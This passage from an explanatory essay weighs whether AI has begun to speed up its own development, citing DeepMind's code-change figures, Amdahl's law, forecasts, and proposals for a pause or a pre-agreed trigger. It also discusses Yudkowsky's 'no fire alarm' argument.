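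DeepMind's own numbers support either reading. AI made 91.3 percent of its code changes, according to 虎嗅's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Only 11.9 percent of the changes went through with fewer than three rounds of human instruction, and people had to steer, correct or rewrite the rest. The article argues that an intelligence explosion is still far away, partly because of Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a whole task gains when only part of it becomes faster. If AI makes a share f of the work instantaneous, the whole runs at most

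1 / (1 − f)

times as fast. If writing code takes 40 percent of a research project, instant code makes the project only 1.7 times as fast. The 91.3 percent cannot go into this formula, because it is a share of code changes and not of working time. The article adds that training runs take months, new data centres take years, and AI cannot easily check its own work on open-ended problems. It also expects self-improvement to follow an S-curve, because once researchers have made the easy discoveries, even steady gains require exponential growth in experiments and computing power.

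Others think the feedback has begun. According to the Chinese news report *Google被传接近实现“递归自我改进”突破 AI行业减速呼声引发新争议* (cnBeta, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that progress had sped up since the summer, partly because AI was doing more of the work on its successors. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, published "Q3.5 Timelines Update" in November 2026. The update's forecasters all think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory.

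That estimate and DeepMind's index could both be right, since they may describe different laboratories at different times. Public measurements cannot settle the matter quickly. Suppose the time horizon had been doubling every seven months and self-improvement cut this to three and a half. After one month, the faster trend would be only 10 percent above the slower one. It would take more than eight months to reach 2.3 times the slower one, which is METR's upper margin of error for a single model. Measuring several models in the same way would reveal the change sooner, but outsiders would still learn of it months after it began.

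In "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026), the researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan question a different link in the argument. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they think the speed of AI's effects on society will depend on how quickly people and organisations change, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. If they are right, someone could forecast the time horizon correctly and still misjudge its consequences, because the two grow at different rates. They recommend reforming institutions and making society more resilient, which would be worth doing whether AI's effects come quickly or slowly.

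According to Huxiu, Amodei proposed stronger action in November, when he asked Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a newly trained breakthrough model to develop the next one. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reprints a public statement that asks for something closer to preparation. It warns that AI development might accelerate beyond human control, and that governments and industry "may need the option to buy time", which they cannot do at present. As in the decision rule for epidemics, the choice between the two proposals depends on how likely it is that the feedback has started and on how much a government would lose by waiting to find out.

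### Acting without an agreed signal

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for many years, argued for early action on grounds that have little to do with exponential growth. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) is about AI that can match people at most tasks. The essay begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75 percent of the time, but in five of eight groups of three, nobody did. Yudkowsky thinks people wait because they fear looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke, but it lets everyone leave without embarrassment.

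Yudkowsky argues that advanced AI will never set off such an alarm, because every sign will be open to dispute. Even experts may not recognise the signs in their own work. In 1901 Wilbur Wright thought powered flight was fifty years away, but he helped achieve it two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that a nuclear chain reaction in uranium was impossible, but he produced one three years later.

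Yudkowsky selected these examples, and concedes that other people said "fifty years" and were right. The examples show that the feeling that a technology is far off is poor evidence about when it will arrive, which is a reason not to wait for the feeling to change, but they are not evidence that it will arrive soon. In his 2017 essay, Yudkowsky used them to recommend starting research on how to make advanced AI safe, which costs far less than halting development and is easier to justify at a low probability.

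The disagreement over DeepMind fits the prediction that the signs will be open to dispute, since people can cite the same laboratory's figures for and against a speed-up. Governments could still agree on a trigger before the evidence arrives, such as a share of code changes that AI completes without help or a rise in a laboratory's capability index. They would have to fix the definition in advance, because a company that counts two rounds of human instruction as full autonomy could reach or avoid the threshold by changing how it counts. They would also need someone outside the company to check the figures.
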